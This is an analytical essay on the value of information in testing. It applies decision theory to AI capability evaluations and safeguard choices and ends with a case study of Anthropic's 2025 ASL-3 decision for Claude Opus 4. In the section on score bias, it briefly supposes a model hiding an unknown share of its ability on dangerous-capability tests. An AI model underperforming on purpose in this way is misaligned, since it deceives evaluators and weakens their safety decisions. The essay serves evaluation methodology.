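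By this formula, moving the prior mean one point closer to the threshold raises the value by about $k$ times the chance that the current choice is wrong. Widening the prior by one point raises the value by about $k\varphi(d)$. This is always positive, so with a bell-shaped prior, more uncertainty always makes a perfect test more valuable. Bickel notes that this isn't true of every decision problem, citing a 1974 counterexample by Gould.

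A developer who ranks tests by the gap in points can therefore get the order badly wrong. Suppose a small update to a well-tested model has a prior mean 1 point below the threshold and a width of half a point, while a model trained by a new method has a prior mean 5 points below and a width of 5. A perfect test is worth about $0.004k$ for the first model and $0.42k$ for the second, about a hundred times as much. The Frontier Model Forum's rule of thumb already allows for some of this because it accounts for measurement error.

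### Noise

Real tests measure the score with some error. Suppose that the measured score equals the true score plus a random error, which averages zero and has its own bell curve with standard deviation $e$. After the test, the developer's new mean $m'$ lies between the old mean and the measured score $y$:

$$m' = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(y-m).$$

An accurate test (small $e$) moves the mean almost all the way to the measured score, while a noisy one hardly moves it. Before the test, the developer doesn't know what the new mean $m'$ will be but can work out how far the mean is likely to move. Chávez and Henrion (2013) give the two facts needed for this calculation in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*. The average of all possible new means is the old mean, because nobody can expect in advance to revise a belief upward or downward. The variance of the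 new mean is the prior variance minus the variance remaining after the test. If $s$ and $e$ are both 3 points, the prior variance is 9 and the test will leave 4.5, so the new mean has a variance of 4.5. The test will then typically move the mean by about 2.1 points.

In general, the standard deviation of the new mean is $\rho s$, where $\rho = s/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ is the correlation between the measured score and the true one. Only the mean matters to the decision, so a noisy test is worth as much as a perfect test would be if the prior were narrower, with width $\rho s$:

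$$\text{value of a noisy test} = k\,\rho s\,L(d/\rho).$$

Noise lowers the test's value in two ways. It multiplies the width by $\rho$, and it increases the distance to the threshold from $d$ widths to $d/\rho$. The second effect disappears when the prior mean is on the threshold, because $d$ is then zero. When the error variance equals the prior variance, $\rho$ is 0.71, and the test loses 29 percent of its value if $d$ is 0, 70 percent if $d$ is 1, and 94 percent if $d$ is 2. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove a more general result, in which weak evidence is worth most to someone undecided between actions and can be worth nothing to someone with a clear favorite.

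Bickel shows how easy it is to overestimate the value of a noisy test. An oil company expects a well to earn 10 million dollars, with a standard deviation of 20 million, and can buy a seismic survey for 2 million. The survey's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. Perfect information would be worth 3.96 million, and the survey is worth 0.84 million, or 21 percent of that. A company that took the correlation to mean the survey was "half as good" as perfect information would value it at about its price. If the standard deviation were 10 million, the break-even point would be one standard deviation from the expected earnings, and the survey would be worth about 5 percent as much as perfect information.

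AI tests can be at least this noisy. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For earlier models, the interval had extended by a factor of about two in each direction. Task length measures general ability rather than a particular danger, but these intervals give a rough idea of how large the error can be. Suppose a developer's prior mean is one doubling of task length away from a threshold and the prior width is also one doubling. A test with the older margin of error would keep about 70 percent of the value of a perfect test, and one with the margin for Opus 4.5 would keep about 38 percent.

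Rerunning a test on the same questions averages out the noise from randomness in a model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two kinds of noise. If each contributes half of the error in the example above and the prior mean is on the threshold, one run provides 71 percent of the value of a perfect test, and unlimited runs provide only 82 percent. The developer can exceed that limit only by writing more questions.

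The formula also assumes that a test score is as likely to be too high as too low. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, also model danger on a single scale, but their estimate is the highest level that any test detects, which can be too low but never too high. A developer who knows the average shortfall can correct for it. But if a model hides an unknown amount of its ability, repeating the test does not protect against the error.

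### A prior on the threshold and a model on the threshold

A test is worth most when the prior mean is at the threshold, because the developer then has no reason yet to favor either action. This is easy to confuse with the case where the true score is at the threshold. If the true score is there, it will be hard to tell from the test which side the model is on, and the answer will hardly matter.

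Statisticians study the second case as the thresholding bandit problem ("bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine). Someone takes noisy measurements of several unknown quantities, one at a time, and must decide which have averages above a fixed line. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares this to an exam, in which every candidate above the pass mark passes, rather than a contest to find the best one. A capability threshold likewise applies to every model that scores above it.

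Locatelli and colleagues measure the difficulty of the problem by summing $1/\text{gap}^2$ over all the quantities, where the gap is the distance between a quantity's true average and the line. They also show that a near-optimal plan gives each quantity a number of measurements roughly proportional to $1/\text{gap}^2$. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) proves that halving every gap quadruples the number of measurements required.

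Suppose each run of the developer's test has an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and errors are independent across runs. The developer judges the model by its average measured score and wants that average to fall on the wrong side of the threshold only about 2 percent of the time. The true score must be two standard errors from the threshold, which takes $4 \times 9/\text{gap}^2$ runs, where gap is the distance in points between the true score and the threshold. A model 3 points from the threshold needs 4 runs, a model 1 point away needs 36, and a model 0.3 points away needs 400. If the true score is exactly at the threshold of 50, no number of runs is enough.

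But 400 runs would be a poor use of effort because a wrong choice about a model 0.3 points from the threshold loses only 300,000 dollars. In *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Cheshire, Menard and Carpentier (2020) study problems like this one, where the loss from a mistake equals the distance from the threshold. They find that the worst-case expected loss shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so quadrupling the measurements halves it. With one model and 36 runs, the standard error is 0.5 points. The expected loss is zero if the true score is on the threshold, since both actions are equally good there. It peaks at about 85,000 dollars for a model roughly 0.4 points away and falls to 2,000 dollars for a model 1.5 points away.

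Before testing, a developer knows only the prior. If the prior's mean is on the threshold and its width is 3, the true score is probably not close to the threshold. It is 2.4 points away on average, and the chance that it is within 0.3 points is only 8 percent. The test is valuable because it will probably give the developer a clear answer they do not yet have. A developer who skips the test because a borderline model would give a borderline result is mistaking their own uncertainty for a fact about the model.

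The opposite error is to keep testing for too long. After 36 runs, the developer's belief is about half a point wide. If its mean is still on the threshold, even a perfect further test would be worth only about $200,000, compared with $1.2 million at the start. The developer is as undecided as before, but much less depends on the decision, so the developer can reasonably stop testing and choose either action.

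This advice depends on the loss growing gradually with the gap. Locatelli and colleagues also treat a version in which placing any quantity on the wrong side of the threshold counts as a complete failure, however small the gap. That version would suit a law that imposed a large fixed penalty for releasing any model above the threshold without a safeguard. Mistakes near the threshold would then be penalized as heavily as any others, and hundreds of runs might be justified. Their general version ignores mistakes within a chosen band around the threshold, which is probably closer to how most developers would see a model that is 0.3 points over.

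*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many prompts in a test set would produce a given behavior with more than a chosen probability. After each run, the method picked the next prompt based on how much another answer was expected to reduce the uncertainty in that count. On two sets of multi-step tasks, it needed 43 to 44 percent fewer runs than spreading them evenly across prompts. It gained little on a set of harmful requests because the model refused nearly all of them, so no prompt needed extra runs. The method gives equal weight to a mistake about a prompt just above the chosen probability and one far above it, so a developer choosing a safeguard would need to add how serious each mistake would be.

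In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on methods for reducing testing effort. They found that these methods save effort by concentrating it where it can still change the result. When two models are close, the methods may need almost the full test set. By the argument above, a developer should often stop testing at that point.

### Four weeks of testing for three domains

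Developers must also choose between tests. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, some of whom work at the European AI Office, argue in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) that a regulator should weigh the information an evaluation provides against the burden it imposes. They add that nobody yet has good methods for doing this. In a simple case, the formula gives a way to compare the two.

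Suppose a team has four weeks before a release and must make a separate safeguard decision in each of three domains. Each round of testing has an error variance equal to the prior variance in its domain. The numbers are again invented.

| Domain | Points from threshold | Prior width | Loss per point, $k$ | Time per round | Value of 1 round | Value of 2 rounds | Value of 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
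| Cybersecurity | 0 | 1 | 2 million dollars | 1 week | 564,000 | 651,000 | 691,000 |
| Automated research | 4 | 4 | 4 million dollars | 2 weeks | 402,000 | 696,000 | too long |
| Biology | 6 | 3 | 80 million dollars | 1 week | 117,000 | 459,000 | 740,000 |

Testing cybersecurity, the domain nearest its threshold, for all four weeks is worth $714,000. Testing biology, the domain with the highest stakes, for all four weeks is worth $946,000. One round in each domain is worth $1.08 million. The best fixed plan, one round of cybersecurity and three of biology, is worth $1.30 million.

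This plan is hard to find by choosing one round at a time because the first round of biology testing looks like the worst use of a week. The prior mean is 6 points from the threshold, and one round typically moves it by only about 2, so a single result rarely changes the decision. A second round adds almost three times as much value as the first because the two together can move the mean further. Cybersecurity testing follows the more familiar pattern, with the first round providing most of the value and each later round adding less.

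Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, studied this effect when the aim is to find the best of several alternatives. They showed that it is often better to ignore some alternatives than to spread measurements evenly, even when all of them look identical at first. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes a practical rule for such cases, which is to find the number of repeats that gives each experiment its highest average value per repeat, then run the experiment with the highest average. When the rule is applied per week, cybersecurity ranks first at 564,000 dollars a week, followed by biology at 247,000 a week over three weeks and automated research at 201,000 a week.

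The ranking is sensitive to the inputs. If the loss per point in biology were 40 million dollars instead of 80 million, the best fixed plan would drop biology and spend two weeks on cybersecurity and two on automated research. The prior width matters even more. If it were 2 points instead of 3, three rounds of the same biology test would be worth about 1,000 dollars instead of 740,000.

The team can improve on any fixed plan by looking at early results before deciding how to use the remaining weeks. Mougan and colleagues recommend such staged testing, starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the early results are unclear or worrying. In their cybersecurity example, testers first show the model the faulty section of a program. A model that still fails to exploit the fault is unlikely to manage a real attack. If it succeeds, the testers have learned little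 and need to run a harder test.

In the constructed example, the team can run one round of cybersecurity tests and one of biology tests, then decide how to use the last two weeks. If the biology result is less than 1 point below the threshold, or above it, which has about a 12 percent chance of happening, the team should run two more rounds of biology. Otherwise, more biology rounds are unlikely to change the decision, and the team should spend the two weeks on automated research. This flexible plan is worth about 1.64 million dollars, a quarter more than the best fixed plan.

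## An insurance buyer who can choose how much cover to take

The doctor and the AI developer each had two options, and a test was worth most to them when the options looked equally good. That result holds for a wide range of choices between fixed options. It weakens, and can disappear, when the decision-maker can adjust the action by degrees, as when choosing how much insurance to buy.

### The strength of a preference

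Delquié (2008), in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, proved a general version of the result. When value is measured in utility, a numerical scale of how good outcomes are for the decision-maker, a given source of information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and less the more strongly they prefer one. This holds under quite general conditions, whatever the person's wealth, attitude to risk or exposure to unrelated risks.

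Suppose a test is equally likely to raise or lower option A's estimated advantage over option B by 10 units. Someone who starts out indifferent will choose A after good news and B after bad news. Compared with always choosing A, this avoids a 10-unit loss half the time, so the test is worth 5 units. If A starts 4 units ahead, bad news puts it 6 units behind, so the test is worth 3. If A starts 10 or more units ahead, the test is worth nothing.

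The example assumes that the test moves the comparison by the same amount however strong the initial preference is. In the earlier case, the two tests moved beliefs by different amounts, so the example doesn't conflict with the finding there that a test of an uncertain model some way from the threshold was worth more than a test of a well-understood model at the threshold.

Delquié's theorem also explains some puzzling older findings. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Hilton's 1981 result that people who dislike risk more do not consistently value information either more or less. Suppose someone prefers a gamble to a sure payment. As their dislike of risk grows, the value of learning the gamble's outcome rises until they are indifferent between the two options, then falls as they come to prefer the sure payment. Similarly, if a developer starts out sure that a safeguard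 is worth having, the value of information rises and then falls as the safeguard's cost increases.

The result is less general when the value of information is measured in money. The most that someone should pay for information follows the same pattern if their utility is proportional to money, as in the earlier dollar examples. The pattern also holds, with a restriction, for exponential utility, where a person's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. For other utility functions, Delquié suggests only that it may hold approximately.

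Two sources of information can rank differently depending on whether their value is measured in utility or money. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes a company with two departments that share an exponential utility function. The first can take nothing or accept an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 dollars. The second can take a certain 1,000 dollars or accept a 90 percent chance of winning 2,000 dollars and a 10 percent chance of losing 2,000. If the company's risk tolerance (the scale of gamble it can comfortably accept) is 3,000 dollars, learning the gamble's outcome before choosing adds 0.142 units of utility in the first department and 0.123 in the second. But the information is worth 459 dollars to the first department and 623 to the second. The second department expects to be richer, so it takes more dollars to produce a unit of utility there. A risk-averse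 company should therefore compare tests across teams by how much it would pay for them.

### Flat stretches, kinks and curves

De Lara and Gossner explain the peak by plotting a person's best expected payoff against their belief. When the world has two possible states, each action gives a straight line, because its expected payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs in the two states. The person picks the action with the highest line at each belief. The highest parts of the lines form a graph $v(p)$ that is convex, meaning it can bend upward but never downward.

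A test replaces the prior $p$ with a posterior $q$, and the possible posteriors average out to the prior. The value of the information is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[v(q)] - v(p),$$

the average height of the graph at the posteriors minus its height at the prior. If every posterior lies on the same straight stretch as the prior, the difference is zero. The more the graph bends between the posteriors, the more the information is worth.

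In one of De Lara and Gossner's examples, the three useful actions have expected payoffs of $3(1-p)$, 2 and $2.5p$, where $p$ is the probability of the second state. The middle action is best when $p$ is between 1/3 and 4/5. They call someone with a prior of 50 percent "confident". A test that moves this person to 40 or 60 percent is worthless, because the middle action remains best. At 1/3, the person is "undecided" between the first two actions, and the graph of the best expected payoff against $p$ has a kink. A test that moves this prior up or down by 10 percentage points with equal chance is worth 0.15, and a 5-point test is worth half as much.

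In the "flexible" case, the best action changes smoothly with belief, so the graph curves, with no straight stretches or kinks nearby. The person responds to every result, but only slightly if their belief changes slightly. This requires a continuous range of actions, which neither the doctor nor the developer had.

### The insurance buyer

De Lara and Gossner's insurance buyer can be confident, undecided or flexible, depending on how likely she thinks a loss is. She owns something valuable that she may lose completely. An insurer charges a fixed fee plus a price for each dollar of cover, and she can buy as much cover as she likes or none.

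Suppose, with invented numbers, that the item is worth 100,000 dollars and her utility is exponential with a risk tolerance of 50,000 dollars. Cover costs 10 cents per dollar, plus a fixed fee of 3,056 dollars. The critical risk is then 4 percent, the level at which she is indifferent between buying and not buying.

If the risk is below 4 percent, she buys no insurance. At 4 percent, she is equally happy with no insurance and with about 51,000 dollars of cover, but she would not choose an amount in between. Above 4 percent, she buys more cover as the risk rises, reaching about 88,000 dollars at 8 percent. The table gives the most she should pay to learn whether the true risk is slightly above or slightly below her estimate, when both are equally likely.

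| Her estimate of the risk | Best cover without more information | Value of learning ±0.5 points | Value of learning ±1 point | Value of learning ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 0 dollars | 0 dollars | 0 dollars |
| 4% | none or 51,000 dollars | 461 dollars | 957 dollars | 2,040 dollars |
| 8% | 88,000 dollars | 10 dollars | 42 dollars | 171 dollars |

If her estimate is 2 percent, none of this news is bad enough to make her buy insurance. If it is 4 percent, she buys a large policy after any bad news and none after any good news, so news that shifts her estimate twice as far is roughly twice as valuable.

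At 8 percent, doubling the shift in her belief roughly quadruples the value of the information. She cuts her cover to about 81,000 dollars if she learns that the risk is 7 percent, and raises it to about 94,000 if she learns that it is 9 percent. Her original 88,000 dollars was nearly right in both cases. A larger shift makes the original amount more wrong and makes each dollar of correction more useful. The value is the product of these two effects, so it grows with the square of the shift.

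The fixed fee causes the kink at 4 percent. Without the fee, she would start buying a tiny amount of cover at a risk of about 1.5 percent and increase it gradually as the risk rose, so she would never be indifferent between two very different amounts of cover.

### Safeguards with a dial

Developers can also adjust some safeguards by degrees, for example by changing how readily a classifier blocks requests or how much use they monitor. The developer in the earlier example had a prior width of 3 points and lost 1 million dollars per point from a wrong choice. With an on-or-off safeguard, this developer switched at an expected score of 50.

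The developer can now set the safeguard anywhere between zero and full strength, with the same payoffs as before at those two settings. The cheapest protection is worth adding once the expected score reaches 40 and the most expensive only at 60, with the thresholds for the rest spread evenly between. The best setting is half strength at an expected score of 50 and three-quarters strength at 55.

Each one percent of the safeguard's strength acts like a small on-or-off safeguard with its own decision threshold between 40 and 60. A test's value for the whole safeguard is the sum of its values for these small ones.

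| Expected score before the test | Perfect test, on-or-off safeguard | Perfect test, adjustable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,197,000 dollars | 225,000 dollars |
| 47 | 250,000 dollars | 225,000 dollars |
| 45 | 59,000 dollars | 222,000 dollars |
| 40 | about 300 dollars | 112,500 dollars |

With an adjustable safeguard, the value of a test has a plateau instead of a sharp peak. At 50, a test is worth less than it would be with an on-or-off safeguard, because half strength is already a good hedge, 2.5 million dollars better on average than either extreme. At 45, it is worth more, because the developer will adjust the setting after almost any result, whereas a developer with an on-or-off safeguard would probably leave it off.

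If the adjustable range had no ends, the graph of the best expected payoff would have the same curvature $\kappa$ everywhere. A perfect test would then be worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2,$$

where $s$ is the prior width. The prior mean does not appear in this formula, so there is no peak. In the example, $\kappa$ is 50,000 dollars per squared point, which gives the 225,000 dollars on the plateau. A developer in this position should simply test the models it is most uncertain about, allowing for differences in stakes. Noise also matters in a simpler way. A test whose error variance equals the prior variance keeps half the value of a perfect test at every prior mean, while for an on-or-off safeguard the share it keeps depends heavily on the distance to the threshold.

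An adjustable safeguard can still have a kink. If every extra unit of strength costs the same and prevents the same amount of harm, all units have the same threshold, and the best setting is always zero or full strength. A large setup cost has the same effect as the insurer's fixed fee, so a developer that must first build a monitoring system faces an on-or-off choice about building it, even if the system's strength is adjustable. Releasing a model or withholding it is also an either-or choice. The argument for testing near the threshold is therefore strongest for release decisions and new safeguards, and weakest for adjustments to safeguards already in use.

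In this example, extra options made a perfect test more valuable at some priors and less valuable at others. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proves that a change to a decision makes every source of information at least as valuable as before if and only if the new decision is equivalent to the old one plus a separate, parallel decision, with the two payoffs added together. Suppose a biology test informs both how strictly to screen users' requests and how well to protect the model from theft, and neither choice affects the payoff of the other. The test's value to the developer is then the sum of its values for the two decisions, so it may be worth running even if it costs too much to justify for either decision alone.

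### When a little testing is worth nothing

On a straight stretch of the graph, a small amount of information is worthless but a large amount may be valuable. In 1984, Radner and Stiglitz described a more general form of this problem, giving conditions under which the value of information per unit approaches zero as the amount shrinks. Under these conditions, information that is useful at all must have increasing returns over some range.

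Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that nobody therefore buys a small quantity of information at a fixed price per unit, and that a slight fall in the price can move a buyer from none to a lot. Biology testing in the four-week plan had increasing returns of this kind. A developer that spreads its budget across many domains may pay for several tests that are each too weak to change a decision.

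The result depends on two conditions. The probabilities of the test results must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero, and a tiny amount of information must not cause a large change in action. The second condition fails for someone who is indifferent between two very different actions. Chade and Schlee conclude that the conditions are strong, but that increasing returns are still hard to rule out in a general model.

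How one measures the amount of information also matters. De Lara and Gossner measure it by the time someone spends watching a steady but noisy signal. Belief typically moves in proportion to the square root of that time. For an undecided person, the value of the information also grows with the square root, so the first minutes are worth the most and watching four times as long only doubles the value. For a flexible person, the value depends on the square of the movement in belief, so at first it grows in proportion to time. A confident person gains almost nothing at first, as Radner and Stiglitz would predict.

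Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects that this approach fixes the kind of information in advance and varies only the quantity. He measures quantity by how far the information is expected to move beliefs, for example by the expected fall in uncertainty. If the decision-maker gets the most useful information of each quantity, the first unit always has some value, and each later unit adds no more value than the one before. If the decision-maker instead gets the least useful information of each quantity, and has a finite number of options, the first units are worthless at almost every prior.

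Whitmeyer's result suggests that a developer with a small budget and a firm opinion could benefit from a test that usually changes that opinion very little but occasionally changes it a lot.

### Rare but decisive results

De Lara and Gossner's example of such a test is a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate. The observer waits for an event that is more frequent in one state of the world than in the other. Over a short period, the event probably won't happen, and the observer learns very little from its absence. If it does happen, the observer's belief jumps. When the jump is large enough to change the best action, even a confident observer gains from watching, and at first the gain is proportional to the time spent.

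For a developer, the event could be a successful demonstration of a dangerous ability. Suppose the decision threshold is 10 percent, as in the doctor's example, because a safeguard gains 9 units if the model is dangerous and loses 1 if it is harmless. The developer thinks the model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Each day of probing has a 5 percent chance of producing an apparent demonstration if the model is dangerous, and a 0.1 percent chance of producing one by tester error if it is harmless.

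A day without a demonstration lowers the probability of danger only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. A demonstration raises it to about 34 percent, so the developer adds the safeguard. The day of probing is worth

$$9 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 - 1 \times 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0035 \text{ units}.$$

If an unneeded safeguard costs $10 million, this is about $35,000 a day, even though the prior is far below the threshold and the most likely result would barely change that prior.

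The value of probing depends on how rare false demonstrations are. If a harmless model produced one on 1 percent of days, a demonstration would raise the probability of danger only to about 5 percent, and probing would be worth nothing. To change the decision from a prior of 1 percent, a demonstration must be more than 11 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. From a prior of 0.1 percent, it must be more than 111 times as likely. Chade and Schlee give an example of the extreme case, in which one result can occur only in one state and so proves that state. Even a small chance of such a result is valuable unless the person is already certain.

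The advice to skip testing when a model seems far below the threshold is sound for tests that can only adjust an estimate slightly, such as a short question set with many sources of error. But searching for a convincing demonstration can still be worthwhile, particularly when missing a dangerous ability would be very harmful. The bell-curve formula doesn't show this because it is based on the assumption that a weak test shifts belief a little after almost every result.

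### Three or more options

A decision with several options can have several thresholds. With De Lara and Gossner's three actions, the best action changes at beliefs of 1/3 and 4/5. A weak test that moves belief by 10 percentage points is worth 0.15 at the lower threshold and 0.125 at the upper one, but nothing at 50 percent. A perfect test is worth 0.75 at 50 percent, and its value peaks only at 1/3. A developer choosing between no safeguard, a basic one and a strong one might therefore run a weak test near either threshold, but only a very accurate one in between.

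The chance that the current choice is wrong also becomes a less reliable guide to a test's value. In the bell-curve example, moving the prior mean away from the threshold reduced both the chance of a mistake and the value of a test. But in *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions*, Barton, Briggs and Fenwick showed that when several medical treatments are compared, the value of perfect information can rise while the chance of a wrong decision falls. They also found that the option with the best expected outcome may never be the one most likely to be best.

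The following invented losses show how both can happen.

| Safeguard | Harmless model | Moderately dangerous model | Very dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Basic | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Strong | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being harmless and a 30 percent chance of being moderately dangerous. The basic safeguard has the lowest expected loss, 1 unit compared with 1.2 for no safeguard. But 70 percent of the time the model is harmless and the safeguard wastes 1 unit. Perfect information would prevent only that waste, so it is worth 0.7 units.

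Another model has a 10 percent chance of being harmless, an 80 percent chance of being moderately dangerous and a 10 percent chance of being very dangerous. The basic safeguard is again the best choice, with an expected loss of 2.9 units compared with 3 for the strong one. It is now the wrong choice only 20 percent of the time, but perfect information is worth 1.8 units. Nearly all of that value comes from the very dangerous case, where the loss is 17 units higher with the basic safeguard than with the strong one.

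As in the doctor's example, the same separation can occur with two options if one mistake is much worse than the other. A middle option makes the separation more common because that option can be too cautious for one model and too lax for another.

Grustam, Buyukkaramikli and colleagues (2019), in *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management*, compared three options for patients in the Netherlands: usual care, nurse support by telephone, and monitoring equipment at home. They estimated that perfect information would be worth more than 4.5 billion euros over 20 years, or roughly 1,600 euros per patient. They then calculated how much of this value came from each group of unknowns in their model, including the costs of care, the number of hospital stays and patients' quality of life. Only the rates at which patients moved between stages of the disease mattered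 for the choice, so they recommended that future research concentrate on those.

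## Claude Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold, May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and applied a costly new safeguard only to Opus 4. It published its reasons and most of the tests behind its decision on each model, so readers can ask which results could have changed those decisions.

### The rule and the safeguard

The policy then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), grouped protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had run all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. The policy called for ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold, for ASL-4, was the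 ability to substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states.

The ASL-3 safeguards were meant to prevent both misuse and theft. Against misuse, Anthropic added classifiers that at first blocked only a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and it paid outsiders to report ways around them. Against theft, it added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the classifiers use a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. In its policy, Anthropic also expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. On May 14, days before the launch, Anthropic stopped requiring this security to protect against sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet and somewhat less protective.

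Under the policy, the company could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it showed that the model was far enough below the capability threshold, even allowing for improvements that others could make using widely available techniques. Otherwise, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and add the ASL-3 safeguard.

Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan: "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

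### The planning trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes a trial that measured how much they helped people plan an attack. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

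Uplift is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Anthropic had judged from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk.

| Group | Average score | Uplift | Chance that true uplift exceeds 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 0.5 to 5% |
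| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 29 to 36% |

The uplift from Opus 4 was below 2.8, within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. The company still judged the result too close to the benchmark to rule out ASL-3.

The last column suggests why. It gives a rough estimate, not Anthropic's, of the chance that a very large trial would find an uplift above 2.8, based on this trial alone. The lower figures come from treating the ± values as standard deviations among nine people per group, and the higher figures from treating them as 95 percent confidence intervals. Either way, the trial leaves about a one-in-three chance that Opus 4 was over the benchmark. The uplift also depends heavily on the internet-only group's average score, because that score is the divisor. If it had been 22.5 percent instead of 25, the uplift from Opus 4 would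 have been exactly 2.8.

A larger trial would have been of limited help. Even on the more favorable reading, it would have needed about 120 people per group to separate Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 from the benchmark of 2.8 by two standard errors, and more participants would not have removed the error from grading. In February 2025, Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1 for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under Deloitte's updated grading rubric, that figure fell to 1.53, a change about twice the gap between Opus 4 and the benchmark.

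### Experts, virology tasks and knowledge questions

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days red-teaming the models, which meant trying to get dangerous help from them. They reported whether release without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase the risk, but had no fixed pass mark. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

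Two long virology tasks tested whether a model could complete multi-step work alone. A score below 50 percent would help rule out ASL-3 ability, a score above 80 percent would indicate it, and a score in between called for more testing. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent. Anthropic emphasized that Sonnet 4 scored below 80 percent, but it also scored above 50 percent on both tasks, so these results did not rule out ASL-3 ability.

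The knowledge tests did little to distinguish the models. The threshold for concern was beating experts on at least 27 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each did so on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic considered the hand grading unreliable. Both new models exceeded the experts' average of 22.1 percent on a difficult multiple-choice virology test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had also exceeded it, so the result was predictable and could hardly have changed the decision.

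Anthropic also tested several versions of each model during training and reported every version's scores, not only the final model's, to the executives who made the decision. Counting the best score from any version makes the tests more likely to detect a real danger but also more likely to raise a false alarm, which is a sensible trade when a missed danger is much worse than an unneeded safeguard.

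### Three judgements from one launch

The same launch produced three judgements, and the tests contributed differently to each.

| Judgement | Action | Main evidence | Results that could have changed the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 is below ASL-3 | Release under ASL-2 | Uplift of 1.70; experts saw no significant added harm | An uplift near 2.8, or a more worried report from the experts |
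| Opus 4 may have reached ASL-3 | Release under ASL-3 | Uplift of 2.53; experts saw substantially more risk | Low scores on nearly every test, and perhaps not even those |
| Opus 4 is below ASL-4 | Release without further safeguards | An expert found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Signs of substantial help to professional weapons developers |

The tests probably mattered most for Sonnet 4. Results like those of Opus 4 would have made it hard for Anthropic to leave the safeguard off, and nobody could rule them out before the trial. It therefore matters more that the participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more analysis and testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

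Anthropic had largely decided how to protect Opus 4 before testing it. In February, after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company wrote that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards." It then decided to apply those safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary. The decision therefore rested mostly on tests of the previous model. The May tests still mattered, because Anthropic also cites Opus 4's stronger performance as a reason for activating the protections. Very low scores might have persuaded the company to release the model under ASL-2, but the results would have had to be unusually clear, since the safeguards were already built and the prior that they were needed was high.

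The evidence on ASL-4 was thinner. One expert spent two days probing for help with designing new biological threats. On a set of creative biology questions with no clear pass mark, Opus 4 scored 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On four of six computational tasks, all the models were clearly below the level of concern, but on the other two a substantial share of answers were above it. Anthropic attributed some high scores to models finding or remembering published answers. These tests were too weak to make a worried person confident. They were enough for Anthropic because its conclusion rested mostly on its prior belief that the model was far from the ASL-4 threshold.

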